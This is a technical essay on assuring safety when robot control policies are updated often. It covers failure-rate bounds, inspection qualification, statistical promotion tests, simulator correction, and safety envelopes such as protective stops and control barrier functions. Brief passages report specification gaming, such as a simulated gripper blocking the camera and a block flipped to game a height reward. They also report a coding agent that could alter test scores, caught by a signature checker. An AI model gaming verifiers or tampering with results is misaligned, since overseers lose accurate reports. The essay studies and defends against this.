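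Before anyone tests the new version, its worst-case expected failure probability is 1 − (0.90 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.001), or about 11%, even though engineers are 90% sure it is no worse than the old one. The figure is this high because, under the pessimistic prior, the new version fails every time if the engineers are wrong. Ten successful tests are enough to make that implausible and bring the figure down to 0.5%. After 1,000 successes it is 0.104%.

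More testing can bring the bound below 0.1%, the limit the assessor accepted for the old version, only if the assessor also has grounds to think the old version might have had no faults at all. If the assessor is 50% confident that it had none, 10,000 successful tests reduce the bound to about 0.004%. Engineers might be able to defend that confidence for a short stop routine, but hardly for a neural network that grips boxes.

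Littlewood and colleagues show that using everything known about the old version's failure rate as the prior for the new one is too optimistic, even if the new version is certain to be no worse. An improvement may turn failures that testing would quickly expose into failures just rare enough to get through the tests.

Old evidence also counts for less than new evidence. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) give an example in which 1,000 failure-free scenarios from a self-driving car's winter operation replace about 120 in summer. The software was the same in both seasons, and they leave software updates to future work.

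A longer record for the old version does not always help either. Salako and colleagues considered a system that must fail less than once in 100 million runs. Assessed without any predecessor, it needs 75.5 million failure-free runs for 95% confidence. Evidence from an older version can reduce this number, but as the old record becomes extremely long, the testing required of the new version grows without limit. This happens because the assessor has given a probability that the new version is worse, but has not specified how much worse it could be. As the old version looks more reliable, the worst case depends more on this unspecified difference.

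Applying the method to a robot fleet requires several assumptions:

- Each demand carries the same probability of failure, independently of the others.
- The new version does the same work in the same surroundings, or in surroundings that are known to be no harder.
- The old version has a strong record of its own.
- Engineers have good grounds for the probability that the new version is no worse.

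Salako and colleagues give examples of such grounds, including removing known defects and adding an independent safety layer. The probability should reflect how often similar changes have made matters worse. If 5 of the last 50 updates to the pallet arm increased the number of dropped boxes, its maker can justify a probability of at most about 90%. Injuries are much rarer, so there may be no useful history for them. The judgement is harder still for a candidate from automated search, because the search selected it for a high score and perhaps nobody knows why it works.

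Confidence also falls over a series of updates. If each update has an independent 90% chance of being no worse than the last, the chance that none of ten updates made the software worse is only 35%. The assumption about the old record is the hardest to meet for the weekly fleet, because version 30 also ran for only a week. The maker would have to run one version unchanged for 150 days to build a strong record that could count towards later versions.

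Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini suggest building the record in stages, an approach that Salako and Muhammad call "confidence bootstrapping". The maker starts with a small amount of operation and allows more as the safe record grows. Running ten arms instead of 1,000 would expose far fewer people to a bad version, but would collect only 200 hours of operation a day.

### When a new scanning motion voids a qualification

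Inspection robots have a more exact target. *NASA NDE Fracture Critical Detectable Flaw Sizes History and Methodology* (Parker, Koshti and colleagues, 2023) reports that NASA requires inspectors and their methods to show a 90% probability of detecting critical flaws, with 95% confidence. The smallest trial that can show this is 29 detections out of 29. A robot that found exactly 90% of cracks would have a 4.7% chance (0.9²⁹) of finding all 29, just under the 5% allowed. With 28 cracks the chance would be 5.2%, which is too high. A robot that misses one crack needs 45 detections out of 46.

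The robot must also avoid reporting cracks that are not there. In its guidance on small trials, NASA recommends a false alarm rate of at most 1%, again with 95% confidence. By the same arithmetic, showing this requires the robot to inspect 299 crack-free places without a false alarm.

Repeating the trial after every update would be expensive, and many good robots would fail it. A robot that finds 99% of cracks has only a 75% chance of finding all 29 cracks in a trial. The maker therefore needs to know which updates require a new trial.

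Under NASA's guidance, the result of a trial applies only to a specific inspector and method, one threshold for deciding that a signal is a crack, and one crack size. AFGROW's *Demonstration of Initial Flaw Sizes Smaller Than Those Specified*, part of a handbook on damage in aircraft structures, likewise limits the result to a particular set of inspection conditions. Taken literally, these limits mean that any new scanning motion would void the result.

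The European Network for Inspection and Qualification (ENIQ), which developed its method for nuclear plants, has a more practical rule. Under its *European Methodology for Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing* (2026), engineers first list everything that might influence the inspection. They then identify the essential parameters, the few that significantly affect the result, and define a range for each. The qualification is valid only within those ranges.

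A crawler might be qualified to inspect a fuselage at probe speeds up to 50 millimetres per second, with scan lines no more than 2 millimetres apart and the probe tilted by no more than 3 degrees. An update that makes it inspect the left side before the right changes none of these limits, so the qualification stands. An update that raises the speed to 60 millimetres per second voids the qualification, at least until engineers show that detection is as good at the higher speed. A new policy that averages 45 millimetres per second but briefly reaches 60 on straight sections is also outside the qualified range, although the average speed would not show this.

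The harder case is a motion that stays within every range but varies something nobody listed. The old policy may always have approached a rivet from the same side, so the engineers never asked whether the direction mattered. If the new policy approaches from any side, the probe may miss cracks hidden behind the rivet. An automated search for faster scans could easily find such a motion, because it can use any motion the rules allow. Staying within the ranges is therefore good evidence only if engineers also compare the old and new motions to see what has started to vary. If they find something, a small trial on that point may be enough.

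ENIQ's *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (2021) gives separate guidance for software that learns to interpret the readings. The qualified model stays frozen. A second model could learn in parallel from new inspection data, but nobody may use its results until the next qualified revision. This approach works less well for motion than for interpretation, because two models can process the same signals but the probe can follow only one path at a time. Engineers could still record the path the second policy would have taken and check it against the ranges before trying it on test pieces with known cracks.

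### Re-verifying only what changed

Some researchers try to update the safety proof together with the software. Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, start with a control program, a mathematical model of how a machine and its surroundings move, and a proof that the program keeps the machine safe in that model. Their verification-preserving model updates change the model and produce a new proof to match.

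One of their examples is a car that must stay more than v²/(2B) from an obstacle, where v is its speed and B its maximum braking. For a warehouse robot moving at 2 metres per second and braking at 2 metres per second squared, this distance is 1 metre. If a heavier load halves the braking, the distance doubles to 2 metres. An update can change the braking value in the model, the controller and the proof together, so engineers do not have to redo the proof from scratch.

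The robot can also keep several models, for example one for a dry floor and one for a wet floor. It takes only actions that are safe in all of them and discards any model that its observations contradict. Within these limits, a learning system may choose whatever action works best. Retraining that system does not invalidate the proof, because the proof covers every action the limits allow.

Fulton and Platzer prove that the robot stays safe if at least one of the models is accurate. The proof would not cover an oil spill that none of the models describes. They tested the method in simulation and translated the safety checks into the test program by hand, which could have introduced errors. The method suits problems such as keeping a distance, where a few equations describe the danger, but nobody has comparable equations for how a crushed cardboard box slips out of a gripper.

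Another approach is to repair the network. *Certifiably-correct Control Policies for Safe Learning and Adaptation in Assistive Robotics* (2023) applies this to a powered lower-leg prosthesis. An optimisation program adjusts a faulty policy to meet explicit safety constraints while staying as close as possible to its original training goal. A further check then verifies that the repaired network is locally safe. This is much stronger evidence than retraining without verification, but a local guarantee does not cover every way the wearer might move.

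Most evidence about robots is not a mathematical proof, so the assurance case has to change as well. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), each piece of evidence has a timestamp and a link to earlier versions, and some claims compare the new version with the one before. Operating figures, such as the number of dropped boxes, trigger an alert when they cross a threshold. Luo and colleagues add a rule that marks a check as stale when a part it depends on changes. Under this rule, the pallet arm's gripper test would automatically become stale when version 31 arrives, while the floor scanner test would remain valid.

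*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that a phased release can leave several software versions working at the same time, so the maker must also show in the safety case that they are safe together. For example, two mobile robots running different versions could meet in an aisle, each following a rule for giving way that works only if the other follows it too.

Even a well-maintained safety case can gradually stop matching the robot as small changes add up. R-BED does not model the effect of accumulated patches, and comparing each version only with its predecessor may not reveal it either. If every weekly update lets the arm move 1% faster, each increase looks negligible, but after a year the arm is 68% faster and has 2.8 times the kinetic energy. The maker can detect this by also comparing each candidate with the last version that went through a full assessment.

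## Testing whether a new version is better

A promotion rule that simply installs the highest-scoring candidate from an automated search fails if the score leaves out something important, such as how close the arm comes to people. It also fails because the highest of many noisy scores is usually higher than that candidate's true performance.

### Separating success from safety

Suppose version 30 of the pallet arm makes 500 picks an hour and strikes a worker once in a million hours. Version 31 makes 550 picks an hour and strikes a worker once in 100,000 hours. If the search adds one point per pick and subtracts a penalty per strike, version 31 scores higher unless the penalty exceeds about 5.6 million points. Few engineers would set it that high. Even if they did, the search's tests would probably include no strikes, so version 31 would look 10% better.

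The maker can avoid this by separately requiring that the candidate do the task better than the current version and that it stay below a fixed safety limit. A finding of "no significant difference" in safety should not count as a pass, because a short test would find no difference even between a safe arm and a dangerous one. Strikes are too rare to count directly, as the zero-failure bound shows, so the limit has to apply to something more frequent, such as how often the arm exceeds a set speed with a person nearby.

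*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) describes a test called Dejavu that scores each attempt separately for task performance and unsafe behaviour. A candidate can replace the current policy only if the test shows, with high confidence, that its average unsafe-behaviour score is below the limit. In one of three simulated benchmarks, a running robot is rewarded for speed, but its unsafe-behaviour score rises whenever it exceeds 3.21 metres per second.

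Of the four methods compared, the one with the highest reward often deployed policies that broke the cost limit. Dejavu kept unsafe deployments within its allowed rate and achieved a higher reward than the other two methods, which also stayed safe. A limit on average cost still permits an occasional severe event, so it cannot replace a protective stop.

### How a 63% policy turned out to be a 56.5% policy

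*You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* (Yu, 2026) describes AgenticRobotics, a system in which a language model runs the whole cycle of improving a robot policy. The model chooses a change, hands the work to other agents, reads the test results itself and decides whether to promote the new version. All the tests ran in simulation, on ten tasks such as placing a book in a caddy.

Yu wanted a policy that succeeded more than 70% of the time and started from one with a reported rate of 55%. In round 2, a candidate that blended the weights of trained networks succeeded in 63 of 100 attempts, and the system promoted it. No candidate beat that score in the next 24 rounds. More training, rebalanced data and several other changes all scored between 47% and 55%. When Yu tested the promoted policy repeatedly, over 1,200 attempts in all, it succeeded only 56.5% of the time, so for most of five days the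 system had compared new candidates with a score that was too high.

A score from 100 attempts is imprecise. If the true success rate is 56.5%, the standard deviation of the score is √(0.565 × 0.435 / 100), or about 5 percentage points, so a single score of 63% would not be unusual. Choosing the highest of several scores makes the error larger. Among 27 equally good candidates, the best score is on average about two standard deviations above the true rate, and Yu puts the overstatement at 9.8 points. It would be about 5 points for an engineer who tries four ideas a year and about 16 for an automated search that tries 1,000.

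The remedy is to test the winner again and use only the new score. In another of Yu's training runs, one checkpoint (a copy of the network saved during training) had scored 53% and the current champion 48%. On 200 fresh attempts each, both scored 46%.

Stopping a test when the result looks good causes the same kind of error. A tester who plans 100 attempts, sees the candidate slightly ahead and runs another 100 gives it a second chance to win by luck. Yu simulated a comparison between two equally good policies, using a standard test and checking the result after every 100 attempts up to 1,200. The test was meant to allow 5% false promotions, but it promoted the candidate 16.1% of the time.

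Errors caused by reusing a test set are harder to detect. Suppose the search scores every candidate on the same 100 boxes, and a coding agent reads the logs and adds special handling for five boxes that version 30 dropped. The score rises by five points. Repeating the test gives the same gain because the candidate really is better on those five boxes, but it may be no better on any others. Only a test on boxes that played no part in the search can show whether it is.

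AgenticRobotics has a locked acceptance test that the system may read only at the end. When Yu ran it, the system scored 53.9%, against a target of 70%. The test had 100 attempts, so the score is uncertain by about 9.5 points either way. Chen and colleagues used a similar split in their study of coding agents. They chose each program by its score on five validation scenes and reported its success rate on ten others. Five scenes give only a rough basis for choosing, since a program that works 60% of the time passes all five in 8% of cases. But the choice does not inflate the reported success rates, because those come from the other ten scenes.

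### The promotion formula

After the false champion, Yu made the promotion rule stricter. For each version, with k successes in n attempts, the rule first moves the success rate slightly towards one half:

p̃ = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

It then calculates w, the half-width of an approximate 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two versions:

w = 1.96 × √( p̃₁(1 − p̃₁)/(n₁ + 2) + p̃₂(1 − p̃₂)/(n₂ + 2) )

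The system promotes a candidate outright only if it beats the current version by at least 1.5w. If the gain is smaller, the system runs a confirmation test in which both versions face the same starting situations. If there is no gain, it keeps the current version.

For scores of 55 and 63 out of 100, w is about 13.5 points, so the candidate would need a gain of 1.5w, or about 20 points. The champion's gain was 8 points. A maker would need about 650 attempts with each version to promote a candidate outright on a gain of that size. The operator can also replace w with a fixed margin. Yu's margin was 8 points, so the required gain was 1.5 times that, or 12 points.

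### Tests that allow early stopping

Other tests let the tester look at the results as often as they like. One type works like a bet against the claim that the candidate is no better. The tester runs both versions on the same series of boxes, starting with one unit of imaginary money and staking half of the current amount on the candidate each time. If both versions succeed or both fail, the amount stays the same. If only the candidate succeeds, it grows by half, and if only the old version succeeds, it shrinks by half.

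If the two versions are equally good, this is a fair game. According to Ville's inequality, the chance that a player in a fair game ever reaches 20 times the starting sum is at most 1 in 20, however long the game lasts. The tester can therefore check after every box and promote the candidate once the money reaches 20 times the starting sum, with at most a 5% risk of a false promotion. Eight straight wins would be enough, because each win multiplies the money by 1.5, and 1.5⁸ is about 25.6. Statisticians call such tests anytime-valid.

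Yu compared two anytime-valid tests with the simpler rules in 200,000 simulated repetitions:

| Rule | False promotions when the versions are equal | Chance of detecting a real 8-point gain | Average attempts to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain of at least 1.5w | 0.2% | Not given | 100 |
| Gain of at least 12 points | 4.9% | 31% | 100 |
| Standard test, checked repeatedly | 16.1% | Not given | Not given |
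| Betting test | 0.3% | 61% | 920 |
| Sequential likelihood-ratio test | 0.7% | 86% | 700 |

The last two tests detect more real improvements and still give few false positives, but they need far more attempts. Ten warehouse arms making 500 picks an hour each could complete 700 attempts in under ten minutes. For a surgical robot, 700 attempts could require 700 operations.

The low error rates also depend on running both versions under the same conditions. When Yu simulated conditions that affected each version differently, the false promotion rate rose to between 12% and 50% for the tests that update after every attempt, including the betting test. A warehouse would create this problem by testing version 30 on Friday's pallets and version 31 on Monday's. Even identical starting conditions do not guarantee identical results. When Yu repeated 100 simulated attempts with the same network and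 random seed, 22 had a different outcome.

Tests on real robots are usually limited to a few dozen trials. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents a test called STEP for this situation. The tester sets a maximum number of trials and an acceptable risk of error. Before testing begins, a program works out which success counts after each round should end the test, so that the total risk stays within the limit. STEP can often reach a decision sooner than a test that must remain valid for any number of trials, because it only has to be valid up to the chosen maximum.

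| Comparison | Success rates | Trials per policy before STEP decided |
|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel, less and more training | 56% and 92% | 19 to 23 |
| Cleaning up a spill, unfamiliar and familiar objects | 28% and 80% | 8 to 13 |
| Putting a carrot on a plate, more and fewer distracting objects | 59% and 68% | Undecided after 100 |
| Putting a carrot on a plate, two different policies | 68% and 76% | Undecided after 100 |
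| Putting an eggplant in a basket, simulation only | 40% and 56% | 131 |

Testing reveals large differences between policies quickly, but differences of eight or nine points take more trials to detect. Snyder and colleagues calculate that, if the measured carrot results were the true rates, a test would have to allow up to about 500 trials per policy to reach a confident decision. They also warn that an inconclusive test does not show that two policies are equal.

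Automated search often produces gains smaller than these. Late in Xiao and colleagues' pin-insertion run, individual ideas added only about one percentage point. If a search keeps every apparent gain that small, some of what it keeps will be due to chance. To confirm an improvement from 98% to 99%, with a 5% risk of promoting a version that is no better and an 80% chance of detecting a real gain, a maker would need about 1,800 trials of each version.

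The risk also accumulates from one update to the next. If a maker tests a candidate every week at a 5% risk, and none of the 52 candidates is really better, it has a 93% chance of at least one false promotion in a year. Tangri and Calliess avoid this by setting one risk budget for the robot's whole life. In the simplest version of their scheme, the first test may use half of the budget, the second a sixth, the third a twelfth and so on, so the shares never add up to more than the whole. The evidence required grows only logarithmically as the share shrinks, so the 52nd test needs roughly three times as much data as the first. Dejavu further reduces the data needed by adding a successful test's share to the budget for later tests.

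### Why the last checkpoint beat every selection method

A test can be good at preventing false promotions but poor at finding the best policy. Yu took eight checkpoints from one training run and tested each in 200 simulated attempts. Yu used five of the ten tasks to choose a checkpoint and the other five to measure how good the choice was.

| How the checkpoint was chosen | Success on the other five tasks | False promotions per run |
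|---|---|---|
| Take the last one | 60.0% | Not applicable |
| Random search | 54.4% | Not applicable |
| Statistical optimiser | 54.3% | Not applicable |
| Thompson sampling, which tests promising versions more often | 54.2% | Not applicable |
| Take the best score seen | 54.0% | Not applicable |
| Betting test | 53.9% | 0.067 |
| Gain of at least 8 points | 51.8% | 0.005 |
| Gain of at least 12 points | 50.0% | 0.001 |

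Taking the last checkpoint regardless of the scores would have worked best. A different checkpoint scored highest on the five tasks used for choosing than on the five used for measuring, so extra testing on the first group hardly helped. The strictest rule led to only one false promotion in 1,000 runs, but it also excluded real improvements and ended up 10 points behind. The false promotion rates differ from those in the simulation of equal versions because these checkpoints were not equally good.

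This is one training run, in which the last checkpoint was also the best, so no selection method could beat taking the last one. In the search that produced the 63% champion, later candidates mostly scored worse, and Yu expects the same comparison to have the opposite result there. A maker cannot know beforehand which kind of run it has. For a robot that works near people, a strict rule may be worth the lost performance, since refusing a good update leaves the robot slower, while accepting a bad one could injure someone. Yu adds that a statistical gate is not a safety certification and that real robots need independent safety interlocks.

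### What 50 successes in a row prove

Xiao and colleagues told their coding agents to aim for 50 successes in a row. If a tester plans a single series of 50 attempts with a frozen policy and all of them succeed, the failure rate is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or 5.8%, with 95% confidence. The team allowed eight retries per attempt, so this limit would apply to the rate of failing even after the retries.

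The evidence is much weaker if the agent can keep going until it gets 50 in a row. A policy that succeeds 95% of the time passes any given window of 50 attempts with probability 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.08. Over ten separate windows, its chance of passing at least once is 55%. If any 50 consecutive attempts count, the average number of attempts before a policy with success rate p gets there is:

(1 − p⁵⁰) / ((1 − p) × p⁵⁰)

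A 95% policy would need about 240 attempts, which eight robots could complete quickly, and a 90% policy would need about 1,900. The agents were also changing their policies during the attempts, so a successful window might include attempts by more than one version. A maker can fix both problems by freezing the candidate and running one more series, planned in advance, whose result counts whether it is good or bad.

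Perfect records over a few attempts are also useless for ranking candidates. In an earlier test of ready-made policies, Yu found that seven of ten configurations succeeded in all 30 attempts at one task, but each could still have a failure rate of up to 9.5%. Yu had also picked that task because the starting policy did best on it. On another task, two configurations scored only 83.3%.

### When the verifier accepts bad work

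All these calculations assume that the verifier judges each attempt correctly. Suppose version 30 of the pallet arm succeeds 90% of the time and the verifier mistakenly accepts 5% of its failures, giving a measured success rate of 90.5%. Version 31 succeeds only 80% of the time, but it sets boxes down with any crushed corner facing away from the camera, so the verifier accepts 80% of its failures and the measured rate is 96%. Running more attempts would not correct this error and would increase confidence that version 31 is better.

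*Learning from Human Preferences* (OpenAI, 2017) describes a similar case. People judged a simulated robot's attempts to grasp an object, and the robot learned to place its gripper between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding it. In *Specification Gaming* (2020), Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind describe an agent that had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it turned the block upside down instead of stacking it. Both cases come from simulation, but a gripper can block a real camera just as easily. This is why the zip-tie verifier described earlier uses two camera angles.

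Adding a camera helps only with foreseen errors. A verifier that works well on the recordings used to build it may do much worse on the final candidate, because the search favours candidates whose failures the verifier misses. The maker should check the verifier again on the final candidate's own attempts. If people inspect 300 randomly chosen accepted attempts and find nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of accepted attempts are bad.

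For the pallet arm, this means looking at 300 boxes. For a robot that drills aircraft panels, someone has to measure 300 holes and may still miss a latent defect, such as a tiny crack at the edge of a hole. In surgery, the equivalent check may require weeks of follow-up. A quick verifier can still reject obviously bad candidates for these robots, but its approval is weak evidence that the work is good.

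A coding agent with access to the results could also change the score, by mistake or otherwise. Yu tested a separate program that recalculates the success rate from the individual attempts and attaches a digital signature linking the result to the version tested. The program detected all six kinds of tampering that Yu tried on 27 real result files, while the system's existing way of reading results detected none.

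### What simulation can add

Simulators also have errors. If the simulated friction is slightly too high, a box may stay in a gripper that barely touches it. A search that tries thousands of ways to lift the box and keeps the fastest may well choose one that works only with that friction. Krakovna and colleagues mention a simulated robot that was meant to walk but learned to hook its legs together and slide along the ground. Differences between simulated and real conditions also matter in less odd cases, such as the two agents that solved Push-T only in simulation.

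Some of the unfair advantages are easy to remove. In a separate simulated benchmark, Xiao and colleagues blocked commands that would have revealed objects' exact positions or let a program restart a failed attempt. Errors in the simulated physics are harder to remove because nobody has a complete list of them.

Makers can correct a simulator with real trials. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, developed a method called SureSim, which runs a policy in many simulated scenes and a few real ones. Each real scene also has a simulated copy. In its simplest form, the estimate is:

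estimated real score = average simulated score + average (real score − simulated score) in the paired scenes

Suppose the policy scores 90% in 1,000 simulated scenes. In 60 paired scenes, it scores 88% in simulation and 80% on the robot. The correction is −8 points, so its estimated score on the robot is 82%. The confidence interval includes the uncertainty in the correction.

Badithela and colleagues tried this on a real robot arm that picked up about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. For one policy, the correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.72. With 60 paired scenes and 700 more simulated ones, the 90% confidence interval narrowed from 18.7 to 16 points, and the method needed over 25% fewer real trials to reach that precision. For another policy, with a correlation of 0.59, it needed over 20% fewer.

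The saving disappeared without the hardest of the second policy's four starting positions. The correlation fell to about −0.05, even though the robot, policy and simulator were unchanged. The simulator had predicted that the hard position would cause more failures, but it could not predict the smaller differences among the easier ones. This is discouraging for anyone comparing successive versions, which may also differ only slightly.

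Running more simulations, up to 50,000 scenes, narrowed the interval only until the uncertainty of the correction dominated. Only more real trials or a better simulator can reduce that uncertainty. The correction can also change with the policy. If the next candidate relies on the excess friction, its simulated scores will be wrong by a different amount, so the maker has to run paired trials again.

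*Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (Chen and Weng, 2026) describes a betting test that does not use paired scenes and counts only real trials as evidence. Before each trial, the test uses a set of simulators to help set the size of the bet on the result, giving more weight to those that have predicted well so far. Good simulators narrow the confidence interval. Bad ones can widen it, but it still contains the true average with the stated probability, no matter when the tester stops.

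In *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (2026), Chen and Weng tested the method on artificial data and on trials of a humanoid, a four-legged robot and an arm on a wheeled base. On average, its intervals were 51.6% narrower than those of nine other methods. The reduction was 32% with 30 or fewer real trials and only 10% with 10 or fewer, so a surgical team with ten trials on artificial tissue would gain little. For two of the three robots, they had no matching simulator and used artificial distributions of results instead, so the gains on those robots do not show how much an accurate simulator would help.

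Dejavu trains candidates in simulation but approves them using recordings of the current policy at work. If the candidate would choose a certain movement twice as often as the current policy, each recording of that movement counts double in the estimate of the candidate's cost. The maker can therefore assess a candidate before it controls a real robot, and the limit on unsafe promotions holds however inaccurate the simulator is. A poor simulator only produces more candidates that fail the test or take longer to pass it.

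The method works best for small changes, because the weights multiply from one movement to the next. If the candidate is 10% more likely to make each of 100 recorded choices, the weight of that recording is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800, and a few such recordings can dominate the estimate. Tangri and Calliess cap the weights, but when the cap takes effect, it can make the candidate look safer than it is. They also assume that attempts are independent and that the surroundings stay the same, and acknowledge that many systems in continuous use don't meet these conditions. Recordings of the current policy contain no evidence about movements it never makes. If a coding agent rewrites the pallet arm's grasping routine from scratch, the maker will have to test it on real boxes, with nobody in reach.

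## Fixed limits that an update cannot change

Showing by testing that a new policy rarely injures anyone can take longer than the policy stays in service. A maker that wants weekly updates may therefore try to make the robot safe whichever policy it runs. The usual means is a safety envelope, a set of limits on speed, force, position or tools that something other than the control policy enforces. The strongest argument for frequent updates has three premises:

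1. Every harmful outcome lies outside a known set of limits.
2. An independent mechanism keeps the robot inside those limits.
3. No update can alter the mechanism.

If all three are true, any policy is safe, even one that nobody understands, and the maker need only test how well new versions do the job. Evidence from earlier versions also remains useful. The pallet arms run 52 policies in a year but keep the same protective stop, so the whole year counts as experience with that stop, as long as the new policies do not place greater demands on it.

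*Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes hard constraints, which always hold, from constraints that hold with a stated probability and soft constraints, which the system only encourages. This section's argument needs hard constraints, but a limit on average unsafe behaviour, such as the one in Dejavu, is soft. Brunke and colleagues add that any guarantee depends on the assumptions behind it, and each mechanism has its own assumptions.

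### Stopping before a person reaches the arm

In many warehouse and factory cells, a laser scanner watches two zones around the arm. The arm slows as a person crosses the outer zone and stops by the time the person reaches the inner one, called the protective field. Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, give the smallest safe radius of that field as:

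R = v × t + h × (t + v/a) + v²/(2a) + C

Here v is the arm's speed, t the reaction time of the safety system, h the person's walking speed and a the arm's deceleration when it brakes. The first term is how far the arm moves before it starts to brake, the second is how far the person walks before the arm stops, and the third is the arm's braking distance. C is a margin for measurement error and for a hand that reaches in before the scanner detects it. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* explains that the full formula has separate terms for uncertainty in the positions of the person and the robot.

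Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, used a reaction time of 0.15 seconds, braking of 2.5 metres per second squared, a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second and a margin of 0.25 metres. For an arm moving at 1 metre per second, these values give:

R = 0.15 + 0.88 + 0.20 + 0.25 = 1.48 metres

At 2 metres per second the radius is 2.87 metres, and the field covers nearly four times as much floor. If the arm stays at 1 metre per second but carries a load that halves its braking, the radius is 2.32 metres.

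The correct limit therefore depends partly on the policy. *Safety considerations for autonomous, modular robotics in aerospace manufacturing* likewise links the space a robot needs to stop to its trajectory, tool and brakes. Suppose the field stays at 1.48 metres and a new policy starts lifting two boxes at once, which halves the braking. The arm would then be safe only up to about 0.6 metres per second. At 1 metre per second it could hit someone even if the scanner and the stop worked correctly.

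*Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) lists speed monitoring and stopping limits among the 2025 additions to ISO 10218. A maker can use them to keep every future control policy within the stopping distance used to size the robot's protective field.

### Force and torque limits

Some robots have to touch people or delicate objects, so they cannot rely on keeping a distance. *The future of robotic disassembly* notes that ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that share a space with people, covers the greatest force and pressure a person can tolerate in accidental contact. Both matter because the same force produces more pressure over a smaller area. A force of 100 newtons produces 10 newtons per square centimetre through a flat pad of 10 square centimetres, but 200 through a metal edge of half a square centimetre. A robot whose updated policy has it carry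 sheets edge first could therefore exceed a pressure limit without pushing harder.

Many controllers limit the torque of each joint instead, because they can control it directly. Torque is force times distance from the joint, so a limit of 60 newton metres allows a push of 60 newtons at the end of a 1-metre arm but 200 newtons at 30 centimetres from the joint. A torque limit also doesn't limit the energy of an arm that is already moving, so force limits need a speed limit as well.

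Xiao and colleagues used such a limit in ENPIRE, where coding agents ran eight robot stations unattended. A gripper that always closed to a fixed width could have broken a misaligned pin, the fixture or itself. Their gripper closes only until it reaches a torque limit and then stalls, so a bad policy can repeatedly press a pin against the edge of a hole without pushing harder. This illustrates the argument for fixed limits well, because the protection doesn't depend on why the policy failed. But the team chose the limit to protect the gripper, parts and fixtures, so we can't assume it would protect a trapped finger. The other joints follow position commands, so the arms need separate limits on position and motion.

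### Handing control to a simple backup

A robot can be inside every limit now and have no way to stay there a second later, like a car that has just driven onto ice. The Simplex architecture pairs a complex controller with a simpler one that engineers trust. In the version that Zhou, Gao and colleagues, in *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair*, describe, each step works like this:

1. The learned policy proposes an action.
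2. A model of the robot predicts where the policy would take it over the next few steps. If every predicted state is safe, the action goes ahead.
3. If not, the backup controller checks whether some other sequence of later actions could still keep the robot safe. If one exists, the proposed action still goes ahead.
4. Otherwise, the backup controller substitutes an action that begins a safe sequence.

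Zhou and colleagues tested this on a simulated car that had learned to drive at 8 metres per second and met an icy patch in a roundabout. Without the backup, the car slid out of its lane and averaged 1.7 metres from the middle. The backup brought it back and cut this distance to 0.81 metres, but the average speed fell from 8.0 to 7.1 metres per second and the lowest speed from 5.2 to 1.2. The car needed a new action every 0.03 seconds, but the backup took 0.39 seconds on average to work one out, a delay that is possible in a simulator but not on a moving robot.

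They then retrained the policy on the backup's corrections so that the backup would rarely have to act. After the simplest retraining, when the ice was removed, the car steered inwards where the ice had been and briefly crossed the inner edge of the lane. A second method, which kept the policy close to the original, averaged 7.9 metres per second on the icy course and stayed near the middle of the lane without the ice. Learning from the safety system's interventions is itself an update and can introduce new mistakes.

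### Control barrier functions

A backup controller takes over all at once, whereas a control barrier function corrects the policy by degrees. Engineers choose a quantity h that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the edge of safety. A filter then allows only actions that satisfy:

ḣ + α(h) ≥ 0

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes, and α is an increasing function that is zero when h is zero. The rule allows h to shrink quickly far from the edge, only slowly close to it, and not at all at the edge. If the policy's action breaks the rule, the filter replaces that action with the nearest one that obeys the rule.

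Take a robot that rolls straight towards a wall and must stay 0.5 metres away. If d is its distance from the wall and v its speed, then h = d − 0.5 and ḣ = −v. With α(h) = 2h, the rule becomes:

v ≤ 2 × (d − 0.5)

The robot may move at up to 1 metre per second when it is 1 metre from the wall, but only up to 0.2 metres per second when it is 0.6 metres away. It keeps slowing as it approaches the line half a metre from the wall, and never crosses it.

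That conclusion assumes that the robot can change speed instantly. At 2 metres from the wall, the rule allows 3 metres per second. A robot that brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared needs 1.8 metres to stop from that speed, but has only 1.5 metres before the line. A person is harder to avoid than a wall because a person can move. If someone 1 metre away walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, the rule requires the robot to back off at 0.6 metres per second, which a shelf behind it may prevent.

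Parma and colleagues avoid the braking problem by defining h as the smallest distance that would occur during a full emergency stop, minus the margin. They compared two such filters with a standard separation monitor, using the same recorded human movements and the same pick-and-place path. In 15,000 simulated seconds, the arm finished 41 laps with the standard monitor, or about one every six minutes, and 994 with the simpler filter, or one every 15 seconds. The simpler filter achieved this partly by letting the arm swerve off its path, which could make it hit a shelf. The other filter slowed the arm along its path and reduced the average deviation by 63%. Both filters need a reliable measurement of the person's acceleration.

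Filters can also prevent a learned policy from finishing its task. In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested two learned models on a real robot arm, with 20 attempts per setting. The two tasks were putting a sponge in a basket and closing a drawer, with an obstacle across the direct path.

| Training demonstrations | Filter | Attempts without a collision | Attempts completed without a collision |
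|---|---|---|---|
| Direct path only | Off | 0% | 0% |
| Direct path only | On | 100% | 5% with one model, 40% with the other |
| Various paths, no obstacle in the way | On | 100% | 65% to 75% |
| Several ways around an obstacle | On | 100% | 75% to 90% |

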